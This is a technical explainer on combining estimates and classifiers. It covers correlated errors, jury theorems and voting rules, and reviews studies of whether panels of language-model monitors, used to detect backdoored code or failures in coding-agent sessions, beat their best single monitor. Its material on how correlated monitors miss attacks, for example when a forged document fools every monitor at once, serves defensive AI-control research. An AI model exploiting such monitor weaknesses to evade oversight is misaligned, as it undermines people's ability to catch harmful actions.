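The denominator is positive except when the two estimates are equally good and perfectly correlated, so the sign of w depends only on the numerator. The worse estimate gets a negative weight when ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 for the probe and camera. The last column of the table uses their readings of 13.0 mm and 10.0 mm.

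| Correlation | Camera's best weight | Standard deviation, best weights | Standard deviation, equal weights | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 mm | 1.12 mm | 12.4 mm |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.98 mm | 1.24 mm | 12.7 mm |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 mm | 1.32 mm | 13.0 mm |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.89 mm | 1.43 mm | 14.0 mm |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 0.57 mm | 1.48 mm | 15.3 mm |

At ρ = 0.8, the best estimate is 14.0 mm, which is above both readings. Strongly correlated errors are usually in the same direction, and the camera's error is usually the larger one. If the camera reads 3 mm less than the probe, both readings are probably too low, so the true value is probably above 13.0 mm. Nisius simulated five million pairs of estimates with standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.15. The true value lay between the two estimates half the time when the errors were independent, but only about 14% of the time when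 their correlation was 0.9.

With the best weights, the combination is more accurate than the better estimate unless ρ is exactly σ₁/σ₂, when the two are equally accurate. But this holds only if the designer knows the correlation. Suppose the designer assumes a correlation of 0.8 and uses the weights −0.33 and 1.33. If the true correlation is below 0.69, the combination is less accurate than the probe alone, and if the errors are independent, its standard deviation is 1.49 mm.

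Assuming the highest possible correlation is not cautious either, because at ρ = 1 the formula gives a variance of zero. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns about this, and *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) suggests that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible. A designer who is unsure of the correlation can rule out negative weights, in which case the best choice above ρ = σ₁/σ₂ is to use the better estimate alone. Nisius adds that the decision to combine should depend on the standard deviations and the correlation, never on the readings, since two readings may agree or differ by chance.

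### How many sources is a panel worth?

If n sources all have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their average has the variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent sources would give σ²/m for some number m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine sources with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such sources is equivalent to more than about 3.3. The formula comes from survey sampling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models that judged the same texts. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

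The effective number compares a panel with its typical member, so it doesn't show whether the panel beats its best one. If a robot averaged nine cameras, each with an error of 2 mm (standard deviation) and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the combined error would be 1.23 mm. An unlimited number of these cameras would reach 1.10 mm, still worse than a single probe with a 1 mm error. In general, a panel of equally accurate sources with error σ₂ and correlation ρ cannot match a better outside source with error σ₁ if ρ exceeds (σ₁/σ₂)², which is 0.25 here.

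A similar formula applies to classifiers that output probabilities. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes a result by Tumer and Ghosh for averaging the outputs of L equally good classifiers. Averaging multiplies their avoidable error by (1 + δ(L − 1))/L, where δ is a correlation coefficient. This factor is one divided by the effective number. The derivation assumes that a classifier's probabilities for different answers are independent, which cannot be true because they must add up to 1.

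### Why an average beats the average member

Averaging does come with one guarantee, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used for panels of neural networks. Let f be the average of the members' predictions fᵢ, and y the true value. Then

(f − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f)²

The proof takes three steps:

1. Write each member's error fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f) + (f − y).
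2. Square it and average over the members.
3. Drop the cross term, which is zero because the members' deviations from their own average add up to zero.

The last term in the identity is the spread of the predictions. It can't be negative, so the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error. This holds on every case, whatever the correlation between members.

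For example, suppose two monitors estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent at 0.9 and 0.3, and it is fraudulent, so y = 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The spread of their predictions is 0.09. The combined prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, which equals 0.25 − 0.09. This is lower than the monitors' average error but 16 times the better monitor's error.

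A combination beats its best member over many cases only if the mean spread is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. The camera and probe have mean squared errors of 4 and 1, so the average is 2.5 and the gap is 1.5. With independent errors the mean spread is only 1.25, so the combination doesn't beat the probe, which agrees with the 1.73 rule above.

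*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to language models that forecast events and notes that it extends to other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score common in forecasting. The guarantee still concerns only the average member, so a published result that a panel beats its members "on average" is almost no evidence that it beats the best one.

Seeking disagreement for its own sake would also be a mistake. Adding an erratic monitor increases the spread, but also the average error. Kuncheva and Whitaker examined ten measures of diversity and doubted that they help much in building panels. In their extreme example, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, but one popular diversity measure has its maximum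 value in both cases.

The guarantee about the average member doesn't extend to voting, because, as *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) points out, a voting panel of classifiers can make more errors than its members do on average.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a choice between two answers, such as guilty and innocent, and a majority vote among independent and competent jurors. Competent means that each juror is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. For three jurors, the probability that at least two are right is

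p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With nine such judges it is right 73.3% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

That figure describes the panel before anyone votes. Once the votes are in, only the margin matters. If d is the number of votes by which the majority leads, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right with probability

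1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split 8–6. Two such advisers who agree would justify the same confidence as the 8–6 split.

Independence is the weakest premise. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors often form their opinions from a single shared body of evidence, so their votes are not independent given the truth. The three models that read the forged invoice also share their evidence. Adding more models makes the panel more likely to read the invoice correctly, but that does not help when the invoice itself is false.

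Even if the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, the competence premise fails when the evidence is misleading. Each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel does worse in those cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and they reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

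One common model of correlated votes puts a number on the remaining error. It adds a shared component to every judge's assessment, and the correlation ρ now refers to these assessments before each judge turns them into a yes or no. It is usually higher than the correlation between the yes-or-no errors. As the panel grows, the error of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive this limit, as does *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Li and Hai also estimated the correlation from the votes of 28 language models. It averaged about 0.6 between downloadable models from different families. For judges who are right 80% of the time, that leaves an unlimited panel with an error of about 14%, compared with 20% for one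 judge.

### Dependence can help or hurt a vote

Correlated errors usually weaken a panel, but dependence can also strengthen it. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2000) lists every way three classifiers can each get exactly 6 of 10 cases right. Across the 28 possible combinations, the accuracy of the majority vote ranges from 40% to 90%. It would be 64.8% if the classifiers were independent. It is higher than that in 12 combinations, exactly 60% in 11 and below 60% in 5.

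The three classifiers always have 18 correct votes between them, and a case needs two to come out right. The majority does best when nine cases get exactly two correct votes each, and worst when four cases get three and the other six get only one. More generally, a wrong majority requires at least two wrong votes, so the majority vote of three equally accurate judges can have at most one and a half times the error rate of a single judge. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2003) works out such limits for larger panels.

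You can't predict whether a majority vote will beat its best member just from how often pairs of members err together. In each of teams A, B and C below, any two classifiers are both right on four cases and both wrong on two, so their errors have a correlation of 0.17. But the majority vote's accuracy ranges from 40% to 80% across the teams.

| Team | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
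|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |

The difference lies in how often all three err together, which pairwise figures don't measure. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading signals from three language models, makes the same point, then assumes that each case has its own difficulty and that the judges vote independently once it is fixed. Under this model, the accuracy of a three-judge majority vote falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. For judges at 60% with a correlation of 0.17, it is 62.9%. The result that voting never does worse than a single judge follows from the model's assumption about dependence. Teams like A are still possible, and only counting the joint errors would reveal one.

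### One strong judge and two weak ones

Suppose three independent judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- The strong judge and exactly one weak judge are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- Only the two weak judges are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The total is 79.2%, almost 11 points below the strong judge alone. This happens even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated, because the weak judges outvote the strong one whenever both disagree with it, and they are usually wrong when they do.

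The log-likelihood-ratio weights used for the jam detectors prevent this. If a judge is equally accurate on both answers, its weight is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the strong judge and 0.41 for each weak one. The weak judges' weights add up to only 0.81, so the weighted vote always matches the strong judge's verdict and is 90% accurate. Overruling the strong judge would take six weak judges who all disagreed with it.

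Two equal colleagues improve on a strong judge with accuracy P only if

(p/(1 − p))² > P/(1 − P)

For P = 90%, the right side is 9, so p has to be above 75%. The other two members can change the result only by agreeing with each other, so this threshold is the same for plain and weighted majority votes. If each is 80% accurate, they raise the accuracy to 92.8%. Below 75%, the plain vote is less accurate than the best member alone, and the weighted vote always gives the best member's answer.

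Combining scores before making a decision is less sensitive to unequal members than voting is. In *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler simulated pairs of equally strong classifiers and pairs of one stronger and one weaker classifier, keeping the average strength the same. Voting did worse with the unequal pairs, while averaging the scores worked about equally well for both. But they did not compare the unequal pairs with the stronger classifier alone, so their result does not show that averaging protects against a weak member.

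### Any, majority or all

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. Suppose three monitors each have a recall r of 80% and a false-alarm rate f of 1%. If the panel flags an action whenever any monitor does, it misses a bad action only when all three miss it, so its recall is 1 − (1 − r)³. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)³. If all three must flag the action, the recall and false-alarm rate are r³ and f³. If a majority must flag it, they are 3r² − 2r³ and 3f² − 2f³.

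The table also shows a version in which the monitors' verdicts are correlated. In a random 30% of cases, all three monitors return the same verdict, as if only one had run. This gives a correlation of 0.3 between any two monitors, on both bad and harmless actions.

| Rule | Recall, independent | False alarms, independent | Recall, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
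| Any may flag | 99.2% | 3.0% | 93.4% | 2.4% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.03% | 86.7% | 0.32% |
| All must flag | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 59.8% | 0.30% |

With independent errors, the majority beats a single monitor on both measures, while the other two rules improve one measure but worsen the other. Correlation raises the lowest error rates the most. The majority's false-alarm rate rises about tenfold and the unanimity rule's about 3,000-fold, because a shared mistake is far more likely than three separate ones. A designer should therefore distrust any very low error rate calculated by multiplying the individual monitors' rates.

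The effect of correlated errors depends on whether they are misses or false alarms, and on how the monitors are combined. If one monitor's flag is enough, shared misses lower recall, but shared false alarms do less harm than separate ones because they fall on the same actions. If all monitors must flag, shared false alarms raise the false alarm rate, while shared misses do less harm than separate ones.

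As with the jam detectors, the best rule depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are bad and the monitors' errors are independent. Switching from a majority vote to letting any monitor flag an action catches 9.6 more bad actions and adds about 2,940 false alarms, or 306 for each extra catch. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 306 false alarms. A company might decide that this is true for large transfers but not for office supply purchases.

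Li and Hai tested how much the number of required approvals matters in practice. They had their 28 language models approve or reject answers, claims and programs with known labels, then used half of the items to choose the number and the other half to measure the loss from errors. Choosing the number to minimize loss, on the assumption that the models were independent, cut the average loss by about 13% compared with a majority vote. Including the measured correlations raised the reduction to about 16%. Neither figure is a comparison with the best single model.

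Majority voting also fails when useful monitors miss most bad actions. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2013) shows that a large panel with limited correlation improves on its average member only if the members' average recall is at least 50% and their average false-alarm rate is at most 50%, assuming good and bad cases are equally common. A monitor with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is far better than guessing. But if such monitors are independent, a majority of three has a recall of only 35%, and a majority of 99 about 2%. Requiring only 20 of the 99 to flag an action would catch nearly every bad action with almost no false alarms.

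Rejecting an action when the number of flags reaches a threshold can be the wrong kind of rule, even if the threshold is well chosen. Li and Hai show that if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a slightly divided vote. Suppose nine monitors each approve a harmless action with probability 0.8, independently. On one bad action in ten, a forged document fools all nine into approving. On the other bad actions, each approves independently with probability 0.2. Nine approvals are then only 1.3 times as likely for a harmless action as for a bad one, while exactly eight approvals are about 18,000 times as likely. These numbers are extreme, but the effect is general because one dissenting vote shows that the monitors were not all fooled together.

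### Testing a combination against its best member

To test whether fusion helps, a designer should run the combined system and its best member on the same cases and compare them on those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose fusion corrects the best member on 10 cases and introduces an error on 4. If neither system were better, each of these 14 cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of 10 or more favoring fusion would equal the chance of 10 or more heads in 14 coin tosses, which is 1,471/16,384, or 9%. Doubling this to count equally lopsided results in the other direction gives the p-value of the sign test, 0.18. A difference at least this large would therefore occur about 18% of the time even if fusion made no difference to accuracy. With twice as many cases in the same ratio, 20 gains and 8 losses, p falls to 0.036.

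The calculation does not use the total number of test cases, so a large test set can still be inconclusive. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers, all built on the same AI model, that identify members of the public speaking at council meetings. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time and the best classifier 86.7%. On 1,000 cases, for example, that gain could consist of 30 corrections and 20 new errors, which gives p = 0.20. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached 94.3%, a gain of 7.6 points instead of 1, which suggests that the correlation was substantial, although the study describes its result as consistent with weak correlation.

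The designer has to choose the best member using data other than the test cases. If nine independent judges, all with a true accuracy of 80%, each answer 100 questions, the highest score will typically be about 86% by luck alone. Using that score as the baseline would make fusion look worse than it is. Trying several fusion rules on the test cases and reporting only the best result would overstate fusion's accuracy.

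Misses and false alarms need separate tests, since ten avoided false alarms may not make up for four missed attacks. The combination and its best member should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. In the table above, the "any may flag" rule with independent errors raises recall from 80% to 99.2%, but it also flags three times as many harmless actions. A single monitor could also raise its recall by lowering its threshold. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for bad and harmless actions, its recall would be about 90% at the threshold where it flags 3% of harmless actions. So only about half of the gain comes from having three monitors, and the rest comes from flagging more actions.

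## Do panels of AI monitors beat the best single monitor?

In most published measurements, panels of language models don't beat their best member, though they often beat a weaker baseline, such as a typical member or repeated runs of one model. The studies appear to conflict largely because they use different baselines.

### One panel, three baselines

The main result in favour of panels comes from *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (Koran et al., May 2026). *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) summarises the design. Koran and colleagues built twelve monitors from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompt and the fine-tuning (further training on examples). The monitors score computer programs, some of which contain a planted backdoor. Of the diverse panels of five, 94.6% beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The best diverse panel of three gained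 2.4 times as much as a panel of three identical monitors.

These figures do not show that a panel beats its best member, because Koran and colleagues measured gains against a single baseline monitor. Jha shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using six monitors that are built from another small model, Qwen3-8B, and differ only in their prompts. The scores below are partial AUC, which is recall averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Random scoring gives 0.05 and perfect detection gives 1.

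| Monitor or panel | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the baseline prompt | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-8B with the best of six prompts | 0.228 |
| Best panel of these prompts | 0.226 |
| Best single monitor among 24 models | 0.803 |

The panel is 52% better than the baseline prompt, and this reproduces Koran and colleagues' effect. But it is no better than the best single prompt, and a different model is more than three times as good.

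Koran and colleagues' other results fit this pattern. Combining monitors helped most with the weakest of three base models, raising average recall from 0.162 to 0.553. Their diverse panels of five did not consistently beat a single monitor built on the much stronger GPT-5.1, which scored 0.783.

### 24 monitors from nine lineages

Koran and colleagues' monitors all shared one base model, so Jha tested whether panels of different models would do better. The pool contained 24 downloadable models with 0.36 to 32 billion parameters, drawn from nine lineages (families that share their original training, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen). Each monitor judged 1,375 programs, 172 of which contained a backdoor. Its score for each program was how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the program contained a backdoor. A panel's score was the average of its members' scores.

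The table shows how much average recall changed when a panel replaced its own best member.

| Average skill of the members | Panels of two | Panels of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter of panels | −0.013 | −0.032 |
| Strongest quarter of panels | −0.175 | −0.287 |

Panels did worse than their best member on average at every skill level, and the loss grew as the members improved. Jha notes that part of this trend is unavoidable, because a stronger panel usually has a stronger best member to beat. The mix of monitors in the pool probably matters too. Two monitors scored about 0.8, but the next-highest scores Jha gives are only 0.455 and 0.407, so many of the "strongest" panels probably combined one very good monitor with a much weaker one. The large losses in the bottom row may therefore be weak evidence about panels of equally good monitors.

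A designer would choose members deliberately rather than at random, so Jha also used this dataset to select panels and tested them on another. The selection rule rewarded skill and penalized agreement between members. The new test had 767 backdoored programs, written by six AI models, and 600 harmless ones.

| Choice | Average recall on new data |
|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 0.733 |
| Panel of three, chosen for skill | 0.723 |
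| Panel of four, chosen for skill | 0.676 |
| Panel of three, heavy penalty for agreement | 0.440 |
| Panel of three, chosen only for disagreement | 0.068 |

The best single monitor beat the best panel of three by only 0.010, or about eight of the 767 attacks. That is weak evidence that the single monitor is better, but running two more monitors brought no visible benefit. A small penalty for agreement between monitors didn't change the results, and a large one made them much worse. Koran and colleagues had already found that panels chosen purely for diversity did worse than panels chosen at random.

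The best panel of two monitors scored 0.808 on the original test, slightly above the best single monitor's 0.803. Jha chose that panel by trying every pair on the same test data, so a margin this small is probably luck.

### Lineage brought no measurable benefit

Jha then kept one monitor fixed and varied its partner. Average recall was 0.008 lower with partners from another lineage than with equally skilled partners from the same lineage. When Jha repeatedly shuffled the lineage labels among the monitors, the difference fell between −0.012 and +0.010 in 95% of shuffles, so the measured difference could be due to chance. With only one to six monitors per lineage, the test could not have detected a benefit smaller than about 0.01.

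Even the correlation between scores depended less on lineage than it first appeared. In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, the average correlation was 0.247 within lineages and 0.142 between them, and a shuffling test gave p = 0.037. After Jha added two monitors, the correlations were 0.232 and 0.168, and p rose to 0.18. One of the new monitors was fairly skilled and came from a lineage that had previously had only weak members. It agreed with skilled monitors in other lineages, which narrowed the gap. The correlation a study reports for "different model families" can therefore depend on which families include a good monitor.

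### Shared signal and shared error

Designers often build diverse panels by choosing monitors whose scores have a low average correlation. Across Jha's 276 pairs of monitors, this correlation barely predicted whether a pair would beat its better member, because two monitors can agree either by detecting the same backdoors or by making the same mistakes.

Jha writes the score of monitor 1 on a backdoored program as

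s₁ = a₁d + e₁

Here d is how easy the backdoor is to detect, a₁ is how closely the monitor's score follows d, and e₁ is the monitor's own error. The score of monitor 2 has the same form. If s₁, s₂ and d are all scaled to a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to d, the correlation between the two monitors is

a₁a₂ + covariance of e₁ and e₂

The first term is shared signal and the second is shared error. If a₁ and a₂ are both 0.6 and the errors are independent, the correlation is 0.36, and averaging the scores cancels some of the error while keeping the signal. The correlation is also 0.36 if a₁ and a₂ are both 0 and the errors have a covariance of 0.36, but then neither score reflects how obvious the backdoor is, so averaging them cannot recover any signal.

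To separate the two terms, Jha estimated d for each program from the average score of all the other monitors. The table gives the rank correlation between each part of the agreement and the pair's gain over its better member. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the pairs in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure of agreement | Rank correlation with gain |
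|---|---|
| Shared signal | −0.25 |
| Shared error | +0.26 |
| Total correlation | +0.05 |

The two parts cancel when added together. Jha repeated the analysis with the earlier pool and with backdoors from each of six AI models, and found that the parts had the same opposite signs in seven of the eight evaluations.

The positive sign for shared error is odd. Monitors of equal skill should gain less from averaging when they make the same mistakes, but these pairs differed greatly in skill. Jha draws no causal conclusion from either sign. Selecting panels for low shared error did not help. With a moderate penalty on shared error, the chosen panel of three scored 0.646 on the new data, compared with 0.723 for the panel chosen for skill.

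Skill explains much of the agreement between monitors. Skilled monitors agree because they find the same backdoors, and weak monitors look more diverse because they make different errors. The skill of a pair of monitors correlated with how much signal they shared (a rank correlation of 0.53) but not with how much error they shared (−0.01). A monitor's skill also predicted its average correlation with the rest of the pool (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of this could be a statistical artefact, since noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything, but a correlation of 0.65 remained after Jha controlled for the spread of the scores.

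The split works only if the pool contains some competent monitors. When Jha estimated d from only the weaker half of the pool, the relation between skill and shared signal reversed. The correlations also cover only backdoored programs, so they exclude false alarms that monitors share on harmless ones.

### Why raw correlation hides redundancy

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, reaches a similar conclusion from right and wrong answers. Suppose a stronger model answers a share p of the questions correctly and a weaker one a share q. Let r be the share that only the weaker model gets right, where combining could rescue the answer, and d the share that only the stronger one gets right, where combining could damage it. The questions both get right count equally towards p and q, so

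p − q = d − r

If the stronger model is 10 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one, the share of questions where the weaker model could spoil a right answer is always 10 points larger than the share where it could fix a wrong one.

A difference in accuracy also limits how high the correlation between two models can be. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong. The weaker model is then completely redundant, but the correlation between their correct answers is only 0.61. Two models that are both right 80% of the time can have the same correlation, but each would be right on about 31% of the questions the other gets wrong. A designer who looked only at the correlation would consider the two pairs equally promising.

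Ali therefore divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow, which gives 1 for the redundant pair and 0.61 for the other. Ali tested both versions with ten downloadable models of 20 to 31 billion parameters, which answered every question 24 times. Each combination pooled two models' answers, gave the stronger model 60% of the weight, and chose the most common answer. The baseline was the stronger model's most common answer, so it already included the benefit of repeated sampling.

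| Task | Questions | Pairs that beat the stronger model | Variation in gain explained by raw correlation | By adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (science and other graduate subjects) | 3,000 | 20 of 45 | 0% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 11 of 45 | 1% | 18% |
| Digital forensics with tools | 98 | 7 of 45 | 8% | 8% |

The adjustment helped a lot on the first task but little on the others. A formula that also used the models' accuracies was more dependable. Ali set its coefficients on SuperGPQA, and the formula then ranked the forensic pairs well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual gains.

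The forensic task is the closest of the three to monitoring an agent, because the models had to examine disk images and network traffic step by step. Combining models lowered accuracy on this task by 3.5 points on average. The two best models were right on 31.1% and 22.4% of the questions, so the weaker one could damage more than four times as many answers as it could rescue. On SuperGPQA, the vote made 34% of the possible rescues and did 17% of the possible damage. At those rates, a second model helps only if it could damage less than about twice as many answers as it could rescue.

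### How often does a majority vote win?

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) reports the largest count of three-model votes. Kim formed every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 language models and counted a vote as correct if at least two members were right. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages.

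| Benchmark | Panels | Average gain over the best member | Panels that beat the best member | Panels that beat a member chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | −3.7 points | 9.95% | 16.15% |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | −2.7 points | 4.68% | 12.81% |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | −7.1 points | 0.61% | 3.42% |

The last column shows the fairer test, because Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the panel on the other half. Panels beat their best member more often on this test, but they usually did not.

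Every panel had the potential to beat its best member, because at least one other member was right on some questions that the best member got wrong. However, the other two members outvoted the best member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

Kim also gives an exact formula for the gain. Let B be the best member's accuracy, D the average share of questions that two members both get wrong, and F the share that all three get wrong. The vote fails when two or three members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs gives 3D, which counts questions with two wrong members once and questions with three wrong members three times. Subtracting 2F leaves every failure counted once, so

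gain = (1 − 3D + 2F) − B

Teams A and C in the earlier example both have B = 0.6 and D = 0.2. F is 0 for team A, so its gain is −20 points. F is 0.2 for team C, so its gain is +20 points.

Some diversity measures mostly reflect inaccuracy. Kim examined one such measure, the share of questions that at least one of two members gets wrong. Across panels, its rank correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a designer who chose panels for high diversity on this measure would mainly be choosing inaccurate models.

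Kohli's nine-judge study had similar results for models that evaluate text. In the first two tasks below, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the third they choose the more plausible explanation, and in the fourth they choose the better of two AI responses.

| Task | Best judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% |
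| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% |

Kohli picked the best judge on the same 1,000 items used for the comparison, which favours the single judge. With nine equally good judges, luck would typically lift the top score by no more than about 2 points, so it can't explain the whole gap on SNLI. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the MNLI result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Unanimous votes on MNLI were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous votes from independent judges with the same accuracies would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

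Verga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that panels of smaller models did better than single judges. According to Kohli, that study compared panels with the average judge, so the two results are compatible.

### Cases that every member gets wrong

A vote can't produce the right answer if no member of the panel gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to calculate an upper limit on accuracy. If the members are all wrong on the same share β of cases, no vote can have an accuracy above 1 − β. The same limit applies to a router, which picks the model that answers each question.

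| Task | Models | Best single model | All models wrong | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% (17 of 330) | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% (5 of 63) | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0% (0 of 130) | 100% |

The limit leaves room for 10 to 15 points of improvement, but real systems achieved little of it. Chen trained several routers on an easier set of questions with 15 models. The best router achieved 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Majority voting did worse. Compared with each panel's best member, it lowered accuracy by 2 points on the easier questions and 10 points on harder ones across all 455 panels of three from these models.

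Pairwise correlations can't determine β, just as they couldn't distinguish team A from team C. In the mathematics test, Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the average pairwise correlation, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. The measured rate was about two and a half times as high. The predictions were accurate for pairs of models but got worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes the gap to a few problems that every model fails, which is much like a common-cause failure in a machine.

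Multiple-choice tests can hide cases where every model would otherwise fail, because some models will guess correctly. Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and asked the models to write their own answers. All the models then got the same 10 of the 79 wrong, whereas at least one model had answered each question correctly in the multiple-choice version. Guessing could also make a panel of yes-or-no monitors look better than it is. If one of nine monitors flags a backdoor for a mistaken reason, the panel will be credited with a detection that may not recur.

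Chen's limit applies to final verdicts, and a panel that averages scores can exceed it. Averaging reduces the random variation in scores on harmless cases, so the panel can use a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate. The panel may then flag an attack that every member scored just below its own threshold.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

The mistakes of better models overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

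These percentages do not carry over directly to monitors that answer yes or no, because two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question are always identical. For such monitors, the relevant question is whether the errors fall on the same cases more often than chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, constructed a measure that covers this:

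similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that, among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

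Judges also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, and found this bias even after controlling for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge that shares a misconception with another model will accept the resulting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

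Adding judges from other companies helps only if they don't share the misconception. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for the others. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, compared with 2.18 for all nine.

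### Where combining did help

The best evidence for combining monitors from different companies is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo had 16 models rate 2,904 records of coding-agent sessions on a severity scale from 1 to 10. Another AI model had inserted failures into the sessions, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. Apollo compared each rating with a reference rating.

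Combining monitors improved both the ranking of the sessions and the ratings themselves. The table shows the best result for each panel size. For panels of three, the best results came from two slightly different panels.

| Number of judges | Rank correlation with the reference | Average error on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.92 | 0.82 |

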